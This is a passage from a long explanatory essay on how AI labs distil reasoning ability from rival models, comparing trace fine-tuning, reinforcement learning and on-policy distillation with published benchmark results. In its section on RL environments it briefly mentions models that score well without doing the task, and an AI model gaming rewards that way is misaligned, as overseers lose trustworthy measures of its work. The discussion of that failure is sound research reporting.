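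Hu and colleagues removed one complication from the s1 result by starting from the plain Qwen2.5-32B base model, before any instruction training. They took all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and had DeepSeek's R1 write one solution to each. They kept everything, including the roughly 15% of solutions that reached a wrong answer. After fine-tuning, the student scored 61.2% on AIME 2024, up from 16.8%, and 50.0% on AIME 2025, up from 8.3%. (A revised version, *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026), appeared in the same *Findings* volume as the paper by Wu and colleagues.)

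Larger efforts followed. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes a model that Moshkov and colleagues trained on 3.2 million long solutions to 540,000 problems. The model won the second progress prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad, which keeps its test problems secret. By January 2026, distilled students with 7 or 8 billion parameters were scoring around 85% on AIME 2024, above the original R1's 79.8%, according to *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026). These students learned from a newer version of R1 than DeepSeek's first students did, and one also had a newer base model, so better distillation methods alone don't explain the improvement.

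### What a worked solution saves

Training on a teacher's traces has an advantage over RL largely because RL can take a lot of compute to find a first success. Suppose a model solves a problem once in every 1,000 attempts. RL can reinforce a successful attempt only after the model produces one, which takes 1,000 attempts on average. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the developer generates about 10 million tokens to get one useful example. A teacher that can already solve the problem writes such an example in about 10,000 tokens.

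DeepSeek's RL method shows why the failed attempts are wasted. For each question, the model writes a group of 16 answers. The method gives each answer an advantage, which determines how much more or less likely training will make it:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so no answer has an advantage over any other and the model learns nothing about the problem from that group. If $p$ is the model's chance of answering correctly on one attempt, the chance that a group contains at least one right answer is $1 - (1-p)^{16}$.

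| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | Average attempts to reach one success | Chance that a group of 16 contains a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 15% |
| 10% | 10 | 81% |
| 50% | 2 | more than 99.9% |

If a student model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, one correct trace from a teacher replaces about 1,000 of the student's own attempts. At 50%, it replaces only two, and the student's attempts have the advantage of being in its own words. Once a group of attempts includes both right and wrong answers, RL also lets the student learn from its mistakes, which a single correct trace doesn't show.

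The calculation exaggerates the saving in practice. A model that practises on easier problems gets better at harder ones, so a developer who orders the problems sensibly seldom needs all 1,000 attempts. One trace also does not guarantee that the student can solve the problem afterwards. And the trace saves computing only because the teacher's owner has already run the search, which takes a lot of it. The Economist reports that American firms now use more than half of their computing for RL and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

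DeepSeek's experience with RL roughly fits this account. Its large base model already solved 15.6% of AIME 2024 problems, and RL alone raised that to 77.9%. Early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on AIME. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the small models repeating themselves and making poor use of long reasoning. That is a different explanation from a shortage of successes, but both could easily be true.

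Hu and colleagues provide a better check because they compared their distilled model with three models that other teams had trained by RL from the same 32-billion-parameter base. If the account is right, the distilled model should have its largest lead on tests where the base model rarely succeeds.

| Test | Untrained base | Best of three RL models | Distilled on 920 traces | Lead over RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
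| HMMT February 2025 (a harder contest) | 1.9% | 20.9% | 34.6% | 13.7 points |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 16.7 points |
| AIME 2024 | 16.8% | 50.6% | 61.2% | 10.6 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9% | 57.7% | 60.0% | 2.3 points |
| MATH-500 | 70.1% | 90.7% | 93.8% | 3.1 points |

The pattern is about what one would expect, although the best RL model had left little room for improvement on MATH-500. The RL teams used between 8,000 and 57,000 problems, and RL commonly needs more than 16 attempts at each. For the team with 57,000 problems, a single round of 16 attempts per problem would be about 900,000 attempts, compared with 920 solutions from R1.

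### The teacher's manner came too

These students did copy their teacher's style thoroughly. R1's traces read like someone thinking aloud, and often use words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Hu and colleagues counted such words and found that their student used them in much the same pattern as R1, while the base model and the RL models hardly used them. The student's answers to AIME 2024 problems averaged about 14,000 tokens, 12 times as long as the base model's.

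The researchers then blocked the student from writing these words to see how much its scores depended on them. The scores fell but stayed comparable, and the student found other ways to change approach or express doubt about an earlier step. So the vocabulary helped a little, but most of the gain came from something else the student had learned along with it. Neither checking one's work nor writing out the steps is style by the definition used here.

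Wu and colleagues removed R1's style from the training data. They had R1 rate each problem's difficulty and then rewrite its own long solution at a suitable length, which cut the average from several thousand tokens to about 720. In one comparison, they trained students on the same 25,000 problems with either the long or the rewritten solutions. Across 11 tests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 57.3% with the short solutions and 53.3% with the long ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student averaged 27.9% with the short solutions and 19.0% with the long ones.

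If the rambling, hesitant style had caused the improvement, removing most of it should have hurt performance. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the long solutions, because the team's published training settings limit each text to 8,192 tokens, so longer traces would have lost their endings. Training on the rewritten solutions also didn't remove the need for long reasoning. The team's best student, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 of them, scored 74.2% on AIME 2024 and still used about 5,000 tokens per problem.

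### Anthropic's own experiments

Nearly all of this evidence concerns mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Anthropic has made broader claims based on its own experiments. In its September 2026 misuse report, it states that distillation can significantly improve coding, data analysis, tool use and logical reasoning, with fewer exchanges than rival laboratories had harvested from Claude. It also states that a model distilled from a frontier model can help people gain dangerous capabilities, including in biology and cyberattacks, even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning ability, which it says improves performance on nearly every task.

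The report gives no figures and no method for either finding, so nobody outside the company can tell how strong the base models were, how large the gains were or which tests measured them. "Fewer exchanges than harvested" is a loose bound, since the campaigns the report describes range from about 400,000 exchanges to more than 151 million. If Anthropic's researchers trained on Claude's full reasoning, which the company doesn't show to customers, their student models had better training data than most copiers get. A fair test would also need a second student model trained on traces from a freely available model such as R1, because any competent teacher might have produced some of the gain.

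The second claim is more surprising, but some public evidence supports its general direction. Hu and colleagues trained their student only on contest mathematics, and its score on GPQA Diamond, which has questions in biology, physics and chemistry, rose from 34.9% to 60.0%. The student can't have learned much biology from AIME solutions, so it presumably already had the facts and got better at reasoning from them. Still, answering multiple-choice questions is a long way from helping someone build a weapon, and Anthropic hasn't said how it measured the difference.

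Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this question, because cheap copies take customers away from it. But The Economist reports that Anthropic's measures against distillers might cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue. A company would hardly accept that loss if it thought its rivals were copying only Claude's style, though it might do so to protect future sales, regardless of what its experiments had found about dangerous capabilities.

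## The case that imitation helps but does not decide who leads

A laboratory could gain real ability from a rival's outputs and still not catch up, because it must do most of the other work itself. Nathan Lambert, an Olmo 3 developer who writes Interconnects, made a similar argument in February 2026, after Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude. He called the benefits of distillation "very jagged". A little data from the best model in an area can bring a large, quick gain if a laboratory has no training pipeline for that skill, but elsewhere the data may help little or even do harm. Lambert describes learning to use a teacher model's text as "fundamentally a research problem". He thought the hundreds of billions of tokens that two of the laboratories might have collected could meaningfully improve their models, but doubted that copying was crucial to their results.

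Lambert has a stake in this debate. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic* (2026), he writes that the Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models, and he opposes a broad crackdown on distillation.

A stronger version of the same view is that distillation gives a model a good start at reasoning but isn't the main cause of Chinese progress. On this account, the large gains come from reinforcement learning (RL), and Chinese laboratories would not slow down much if they lost access to American models.

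### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

There is good evidence that strong models can be disappointing teachers. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 open reasoning models each solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems. They then trained five base models on each teacher's solutions, making 55 teacher-student pairs. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests for some of the pairs.

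| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen2.5-7B student | Qwen3-14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1% | 47.3% | 77.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3% | 40.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3% | 51.8% | 76.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2% | 52.0% | 77.4% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 72.7% | 35.2% | 54.1% |

Training on the outputs of a 4-billion-parameter model that anyone can download improved these students about as much as training on R1's outputs did, or more. A laboratory may therefore not need a rival's best model to train its own for contest mathematics. The study did not include closed models as teachers or test long tasks with tools, where Lambert thought Claude had most to offer.

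Yang and colleagues could largely predict which solutions would help. For each token $t_k$ in a solution, they looked up its rank among the student's own guesses and its surprisal, which is higher the less probable the student found it:

$$\text{rank-surprisal ratio} = \frac{\sum_k \operatorname{rank}(t_k)}{\sum_k -\log p_\theta(t_k)}$$

Students trained on solutions with a low ratio performed better, and the rank correlation between the ratio and student performance averaged 0.86 in absolute value. A low ratio means that the student would probably not have written the text itself, but that most of the tokens were still among its leading candidates. A student learns little from text it can entirely predict, but it also has difficulty learning from text that is too unfamiliar.

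A teacher model's style can do enough damage to hide the useful ability it passes on. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, trained Qwen3-8B, which already reasoned at length, on GPT-OSS-120B's answers to 80,000 programming questions. Its score on OJBench, a set of contest programming problems, fell from 18.75% to 8.73%. The researchers then had the two models write the reasoning together. Qwen wrote linking phrases such as "Okay, let's see", GPT-OSS wrote the problem-specific steps, and small classifiers decided where each should stop. After training on these mixed texts instead, the student scored 25.43%.

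Huang and colleagues think that a base model picks up a new style fairly easily, while a model with settled reasoning habits does not. If so, plain copying works worst for a laboratory that already has a good reasoning model, which describes the most serious rivals. (GPT-OSS was also a poor teacher for Yang's base models, so the difference may not be sharp.)

A teacher's strength still matters. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) compared three teachers on the same prompts, and the strongest, a later version of R1, produced the best student.

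### Why reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts

The technical core of the middle view is that RL trains a model on what it does itself. The aim is to raise the average reward $J$, and the direction in which to change the weights is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[A(y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the student, $y$ is one of its attempts at problem $x$, and $A(y)$ is that attempt's advantage over the student's other attempts. The subscript $y \sim p_\theta$ means that the average runs over the student's own attempts. Unlike a rival's solution, those attempts show which of the student's habits lead to right answers and which lead to mistakes.

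A developer could still try to use the rival's text by weighting each solution by $p_\theta(y)/q(y)$, the student's probability of writing it divided by the teacher's. But an outside customer doesn't know $q(y)$, and even if they did, the weights would be nearly useless for long texts. If the student is typically 99% as likely as the teacher to choose each token, the weight for a 1,000-token solution is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, so the solution would have almost no effect on training. Without the weights, the developer is doing ordinary imitation.

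So a laboratory has to generate the attempts on its own chips. For tasks that involve tools, it also needs an environment where the model can practise. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, trained a model on more than 100,000 programming tasks. Its engineers built software that tried to set up a working copy of each project and succeeded 70% of the time, and they ran more than 10,000 of these environments at once. A laboratory also has to stop the model from scoring well without doing the task and deal with checkers that mark right answers wrong, and buying a rival's answers doesn't solve either problem.

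Supporters of the stronger view add that a laboratory can start RL without a teacher. DeepSeek trained its large base model by RL alone, with no worked solutions. A developer can also have its own model try each problem many times, fine-tune it on the successful attempts, and repeat. This takes more computing than buying solutions.

The argument has grown stronger with time. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all companies were then spending little on reinforcement learning (RL), so several of them could turn a strong pretrained model into a good reasoning model. He expected this to end as spending rose. The more of a model's ability comes from RL, the less of it a rival can gain by training on the model's outputs.

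### What a rival's model can still contribute to RL

One reply is that a better start makes RL more efficient. A student trained on the rival's text still has to make its own attempts, but it reaches its first successes sooner and wastes fewer attempts. Defenders of the middle view answer that first successes are rarely what limits RL, and that the variety and reliability of the tasks matter more. These claims can both be true at different stages. The better start helps a lot when a laboratory has no model that can do a task, and helps less once it has one, because its own model can then write the starting examples.

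A customer can also pay to use a rival's model for other jobs in the RL pipeline, such as writing tasks, building practice environments and grading attempts. These jobs are substantial. Of the roughly 320,000 agent tasks that Xiaomi lists for MiMo-V2-Flash, about 230,000 had machine-written prompts, and another language model graded some of MiMo-V2-Flash's work outside those tasks. Xiaomi doesn't name the models it used, and they may well have been its own, but a lab with a weaker model could use a stronger one from a rival for the same work.

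Lambert accepts part of this. His May essay for Interconnects lists checking answers for RL among the standard uses of distillation. But he thought the grading requests that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek were very unlikely to have been used in a live training run, because DeepSeek had spread its access so widely. DeepSeek could still have used stored grades to train its own grader.

These replies weaken the claim that a rival's model cannot help with RL. The claim about computing holds, because the student must still produce every attempt.

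### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an attempt and the teacher model scores every token in it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) explains the appeal with a chess analogy. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and learning only who won. Training on a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a strong player grade each of the beginner's own moves.

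A model trained on a rival's outputs has trouble in situations those outputs don't cover, and this matters most in long tasks. If the student model has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake its teacher never makes, it will make at least one such mistake in about 39% of 50-step tasks. Its training contains no examples of how to recover.

The standard method compares the two models' probabilities for each token $y_t$ that the student wrote:

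$$\text{penalty}_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the student writes "add" after giving that word a probability of 60%, where the teacher would have given it 5%. The penalty is $\log(0.60/0.05)$, or about 2.5, and training makes "add" less likely at that point. Averaged over many attempts, these penalties equal the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the student's distribution first, whereas ordinary distillation puts the teacher's first.

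On-policy distillation can be very efficient. In figures from Alibaba's Qwen team that Thinking Machines reprints, a student scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after training on teachers' text. From that starting point, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800, excluding the compute used to make the teacher. In Thinking Machines' own test, training on 400,000 written solutions brought an 8-billion-parameter student to 60%. The company estimated that reaching 70% the same way would take about 2 million solutions, while on-policy distillation reached it with about 77,000 further prompts.

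DeepSeek now relies on this method. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the lab trained more than ten specialist models with RL in fields such as mathematics and programming, then merged them into one through on-policy distillation. It compared the student's and teachers' probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which made training more stable than scoring only the token the student had written. This comparison requires running the teachers, so DeepSeek needed their weights.

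A customer of a closed model can't do this because the providers of models such as GPT-5 and Claude return only text, as *SODA* (2026) notes. Several substitutes need only text.

| Method | What the teacher must supply | Possible with a closed rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | Its answers | Yes |
| On-policy distillation over the whole vocabulary | Its probability for every possible token, at each point in the student's text | No |
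| On-policy distillation on the written tokens | Its probability for each token the student wrote | Only if the provider returns those probabilities |
| Grading the student's attempts | Written grades or criteria | Yes |
| Correcting the student's failures | Rewritten steps | Yes |
| Training a second model to tell student from teacher | Its answers | Yes |

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* used the last of these methods to train the Qwen student that scored comparably to GPT-5-Chat in everyday conversation. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell the teacher's replies from the student's, and the student is rewarded for replies that look like the teacher's. Someone trying to transfer style would choose the same reward. In a later comparison on mathematics, the method raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student's score on AIME 2024 only from 24.2% to 27.5%.

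That comparison comes from *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports much larger gains from having the teacher grade the student's attempts. For each problem, the teacher is given four of its own answers and eight of the student's attempts, and writes between 4 and 12 criteria for a good solution. It then checks each attempt against each criterion without being told which model wrote it, and RL rewards the attempts that meet more criteria. With GPT-5.2-chat as teacher, the student reached 65.0% on AIME 2024.

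They also ran a comparison with an open teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, so that they could include standard on-policy distillation, which uses the teacher's probabilities. Averaged over four mathematics tests, fine-tuning on the teacher's answers recovered about 4% of the gap between student and teacher, standard on-policy distillation recovered 42%, and grading with written criteria recovered 74%. A customer who has only the teacher's text is therefore not always worse off than one who has its probabilities.

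To explain this result, the researchers measured how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones in a fixed set of the student's attempts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The criteria scored 0.90. The teacher's probability for the text scored 0.35, worse than chance, perhaps because the teacher assigned higher probability to fluent but faulty reasoning than to correct reasoning in an unfamiliar style. During training with the criteria, the student's wording at first became more like the teacher's, then moved away again while the student's accuracy kept rising.

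These gains may be smaller than they look, for two reasons. The student was a finished Qwen model with its long reasoning switched off, so part of the improvement may come from ability it already had. The main comparisons also leave out ordinary RL with a program checking the answers, so they don't show how much the teacher added. The method also needs constant access to the rival model, since every training step sends it 256 attempts to grade.

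Supervising long tasks takes fewer resources when the teacher corrects failures. Ishmam and Marino had the teacher read a failed browser session, find the first step that went wrong and rewrite the student's reasoning, notes and commands from there on. Their students beat both those trained by RL on success or failure alone and those trained only on the teacher's sessions.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

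Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, holds that a student model can never be more capable than its teacher. He suggests that letting Chinese laboratories copy might even help keep them behind. (He also thinks that the people who build the student can still overtake, and that losing access would be only a "temporary setback" for those who rely on it.)

His claim holds up well as a rule of thumb for plain copying. In all 55 of Yang and colleagues' pairs, the student scored below its teacher. On-policy distillation can even make a student worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that RL had improved and distilled its pre-RL version back into it. The student lost everything it had gained from RL. Using a related 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher had almost the same effect, even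 though it scored slightly higher than the student, because it also reasoned like the pre-RL version.

In Interconnects, Lambert considers it unlikely, though not impossible, that a copier will pass the leader. His example of how it could happen is Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, which was for a time ahead of Opus, the large one. He attributes much of this to Anthropic having distilled Sonnet well from internal versions of Opus, and thinks the version was Sonnet 3.5. But Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, had already written that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet, so if Lambert has the right version, the example fails.

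A student can still exceed its source when something other than that source adds information, which can happen in at least three ways.

A student model with several teachers can acquire a combination of strengths that no single teacher has. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash by on-policy distillation from a group of its own specialist models. On seven tests where the best teacher was a separate model, the student beat that teacher on five, by at most 1.8 points. On BrowseComp, which tests web search, it fell 6.3 points short. The practical benefit was a single model that came close to the best specialist in most fields. A laboratory that copies from several companies could hope for something similar, but it would have to train on text from their models.

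Filtering a teacher's answers adds information about which ones are right. If a teacher solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, eight attempts will include at least one correct solution 94% of the time. Keeping only the correct solutions gives the student better examples than the teacher's average reply. This works when a program can check the answer, but much less well for essays or advice.

Further RL does not limit a student to its teacher's level, because the reward comes from the task rather than the teacher. Xiaomi's engineers point out that a distilled student can go through RL again and become a stronger teacher for the next student. But a laboratory has to use its own computing for this stage. To pass the leader, a copier must also do more RL than the leader, or do it better, while the leader keeps training.

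## Whether the student gains new ability or better use of what it had

The three views differ first on what a student model learns from a teacher's text. In one AIME 2024 problem, all 900 residents of a town own a bag of candy hearts. The problem gives the number of residents who own each of three other things, a diamond ring, a set of golf clubs and a garden spade. Exactly two of the four things are owned by 437 residents, and exactly three by 234. The solver has to find how many residents own all four.

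A worked solution could give a student a fact it lacked, such as a counting formula. It could demonstrate a method, such as writing one equation for the number of people and another for the number of possessions. Or it could encourage the habit of working at length and checking, so that a student that gets a negative number of people looks for the mistake.

Copying adds ability if students mainly pick up facts and methods. If they mainly pick up the habit, copying helps them use what they already learned in pretraining, and a lab could probably get the same habit from a freely available model or through its own RL.

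### Damaging the traces

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) investigated this by damaging the training text in different ways. They started with 4,618 correct traces written by QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version of the traces and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests.

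| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the student before training) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
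| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Training only on traces with wrong answers lowered the score by 3.2 points, while shuffling the steps eliminated the gain. Differences of two or three points mean little here, because two of the four tests have 40 questions or fewer. For instance, removing a fifth of the words like "wait" gave a slightly lower score than removing all of them. But the gap between the effects of changing the steps' content and changing their order is too large to dismiss as noise.

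The students trained on shuffled or deleted steps copied the teacher's reasoning style without its capability. Those trained on shuffled steps wrote longer replies than the student trained on intact traces, and more than 92% of their replies opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. The student trained with 67% of the steps deleted wrote nine times as much as before training and used such words 45 times as often, but its score fell.

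The successful students learned how each step should follow from the ones before it, including when to check a result, what to go back to, and which case comes next. This structure is closest to method and habit. It differs from style because changing it changes whether the answer is right, and from knowledge in the usual sense because a shuffled trace contains the same facts and calculations as the original. Li, Cao and colleagues also got similar gains by updating less than 5% of the student's parameters, a technique that earlier research had found to work poorly for teaching facts.

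The claim in their subtitle that structure, "not content, is what matters" is too strong. Suppose the right digit at one point in a solution is 7. If 70% of digits are replaced at random, 7 appears there 37% of the time (30% left alone, plus a tenth of the other 70%), while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. The student's best prediction is still 7. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the student learns that numbers are arbitrary, which would explain the collapse to 2.7%. So students can tolerate a lot of random error, as long as the right content appears more often than any particular wrong alternative. Similarly, a trace with a wrong final answer may contain only one bad step.

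### Giving the model many attempts

A model that solves a problem once in 50 tries will usually fail it on an ordinary test, although it has the ability in some form. To detect this ability, researchers let the model try each problem $k$ times and count the problem as solved if any attempt is right. The share of problems solved is called pass@k, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, as with RL's groups of 16 attempts.

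For example, a model might solve three test problems 30%, 20% and 2% of the time before training, and 90%, 80% and 0% of the time afterward.

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 68% | 96% |
| After training | 57% | 67% | 67% |

The model's accuracy has more than tripled, but it can solve fewer problems than before. In practice nobody knows $p$, so researchers collect $n$ attempts at a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from them would include a correct one:

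$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning (RL) often mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B by RL on 2,000 contest problems and tested it on 821 others. The share it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version that another team had trained by RL solved 19, all of them among those 23.

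The town problem was one of the 23. In a solution the researchers selected, the untrained model first got a negative number of people, wrote that this was impossible, tried a second approach that also failed, and reached the right answer, 73, on its third. It already had the method and the habit of checking, but didn't use them reliably.

With so many attempts, some successes could be luck, since 1,024 random guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind correct answers to problems the base model rarely solved. After setting aside one unclear case, they found at least one sound solution for five of six problems.

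By contrast, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, trained on R1's traces, had a higher pass@k than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every $k$ Yue and colleagues tested. They concluded that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning and so widen the set of problems it can solve. This is some of the best evidence that students gain new ability, but it comes from a single distilled model.

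### Does the widening come from knowledge?

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, found the same widening in DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student. Its pass@256 on AIME 2025 was 70.0%, compared with 56.7% for its base model, a difference of four problems. Doubling the base model's attempts to 512 didn't raise its score.

To find out why, they trained a second student from the same base model. They had the base model try 7,500 problems 256 times each, discarded those it never solved, and trained it on QwQ-32B's correct solutions to the rest. In principle, this student could learn how the teacher reasoned but little about solving problems it couldn't already solve. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but as $k$ grew, its advantage over the base model disappeared and sometimes reversed. Of 18 problems that the base model had solved between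 one and four times in 256 attempts, this student never solved 7, while DeepSeek's student never solved 2.

Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation widens what a model can solve only when it brings new knowledge, and that learning the teacher's reasoning patterns alone works much like RL. Their experiment supports the claim about reasoning patterns better than the claim about new knowledge. DeepSeek's student had about 800,000 training examples and theirs had at most 30,000, so the extra problems DeepSeek's student solved could have come from more practice or a wider range of methods. Kim and colleagues didn't measure which facts either student had gained.

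They also found evidence against the idea that RL only repeats what a base model can already write. Training the base model on its own correct solutions raised its test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Training it on solutions from its RL-trained version raised accuracy to 74.2%, close to that version's 74.8%. The RL-trained version's solutions were therefore better to learn from, even though RL hadn't widened the set of problems the model could solve.

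### Retests in 2026

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation and reinforcement learning (RL) on the same questions, which earlier studies often had not done. RL gave higher accuracy in almost every case, but distillation gave higher pass@k when $k$ was large. Distillation followed by RL gave the highest accuracy, although the team had the resources to test this combination only on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

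Javaheri and colleagues explain the difference by what each method penalises. Training on a teacher's text heavily penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher writes, so the student spreads its probability over many approaches, including some it will carry out badly. RL concentrates probability on whatever already earns a reward. A difference in teachers may explain why the accuracy result appears to contradict that of Hu and colleagues, whose distilled student beat three RL models. Hu's teacher was R1, while Javaheri and colleagues mostly used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by RL, from which a student probably had less to learn.

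This kind of widening may not require a stronger teacher. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) prepared a model for RL by training it either on varied solutions of its own or on 16 traces per question from QwQ-32B. After RL, the version trained on its own solutions had higher pass@64 and at least comparable accuracy. Its training solutions were also more varied than QwQ's, by the study's measure. If this holds for larger models, part of what a rival's traces provide is variety, which a laboratory can produce with its own model.

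Researchers also dispute the claim that RL can't widen the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model when the training follows a curriculum. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found signs that RL widens what models can solve when they use a search tool. Some of their questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Out of 100 such questions, the starting model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts. It solved 81 after RL, but only 73 after supervised training on example searches.

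These counts are small. RL gained five questions and lost one, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The evidence for a difference between RL and imitation is stronger. RL solved nine questions that imitation didn't, and imitation solved one that RL didn't, a split that would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But the example searches came from the dataset's own annotations, not from a stronger model. The experiment shows that imitating 200 tidy demonstrations can narrow what a model does, but it doesn't show that imitating a rival's full agent records would do the same.

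Training a student to copy solutions to problems far beyond its ability may not help much either. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) used 738 very hard problems, including ones that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 512 attempts. Reinforcement learning gained nothing because it had no successes to reinforce. Plain fine-tuning on the correct solutions lowered the model's scores on most tests. The study's own method, which uses the solutions as feedback, did best on most of them, so the solutions contained useful information that the students couldn't absorb by simple copying.

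### How far the base model sets the limit

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that good traces mainly bring out ability a model already has. It argues that pretraining supplies the mathematics and that a few hundred examples show the model how to use it. Ye, Huang and colleagues selected 817 problems from tens of millions, paired them with careful solutions from people and from models including R1, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. *LIMA* had made a similar argument about conversation.

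"LIMO: Less Is More for Reasoning" tested the role of pretraining by training an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same examples as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The two models have the same architecture and number of parameters, but the older one was pretrained on weaker data, especially in mathematics and programming. After training, the older model scored 10.0% on AIME, against 57.1% for the newer one, and 60.4% on MATH-500, against 94.8%. Since the training examples were identical, most of the difference must come from what each model had already learned. The comparison omits the older model's scores before training, so it is unclear how much that model improved.

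The improvement also carried over to another language. None of the 817 problems was in Chinese, but the newer model's score on questions from Chinese graduate entrance exams rose from 48.2% to 73.4%. Memorising solutions wouldn't by itself produce that gain. The gain is what one would expect if training had improved how the student used mathematics it already had.

Li, Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern across several students. Fine-tuning on traces raised scores on a set of olympiad problems about as much as giving the original model between 2 and 16 attempts and keeping the best one. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, gained very little from 17,000 traces. Yet DeepSeek's student built on a Llama model of that size scored 50.4% on AIME 2024 after training on 800,000 examples. The base model seems to limit the gains from a small set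 of traces much more than those from a very large set.

Small models can learn less from better teachers than from weaker ones. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of six sizes on solutions to the same 7,500 problems. They compared QwQ's long traces with ordinary short solutions, and solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter one. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

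| Student size | Long traces | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| 1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| 3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| 7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| 14B | 59.2% | 54.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| 32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |

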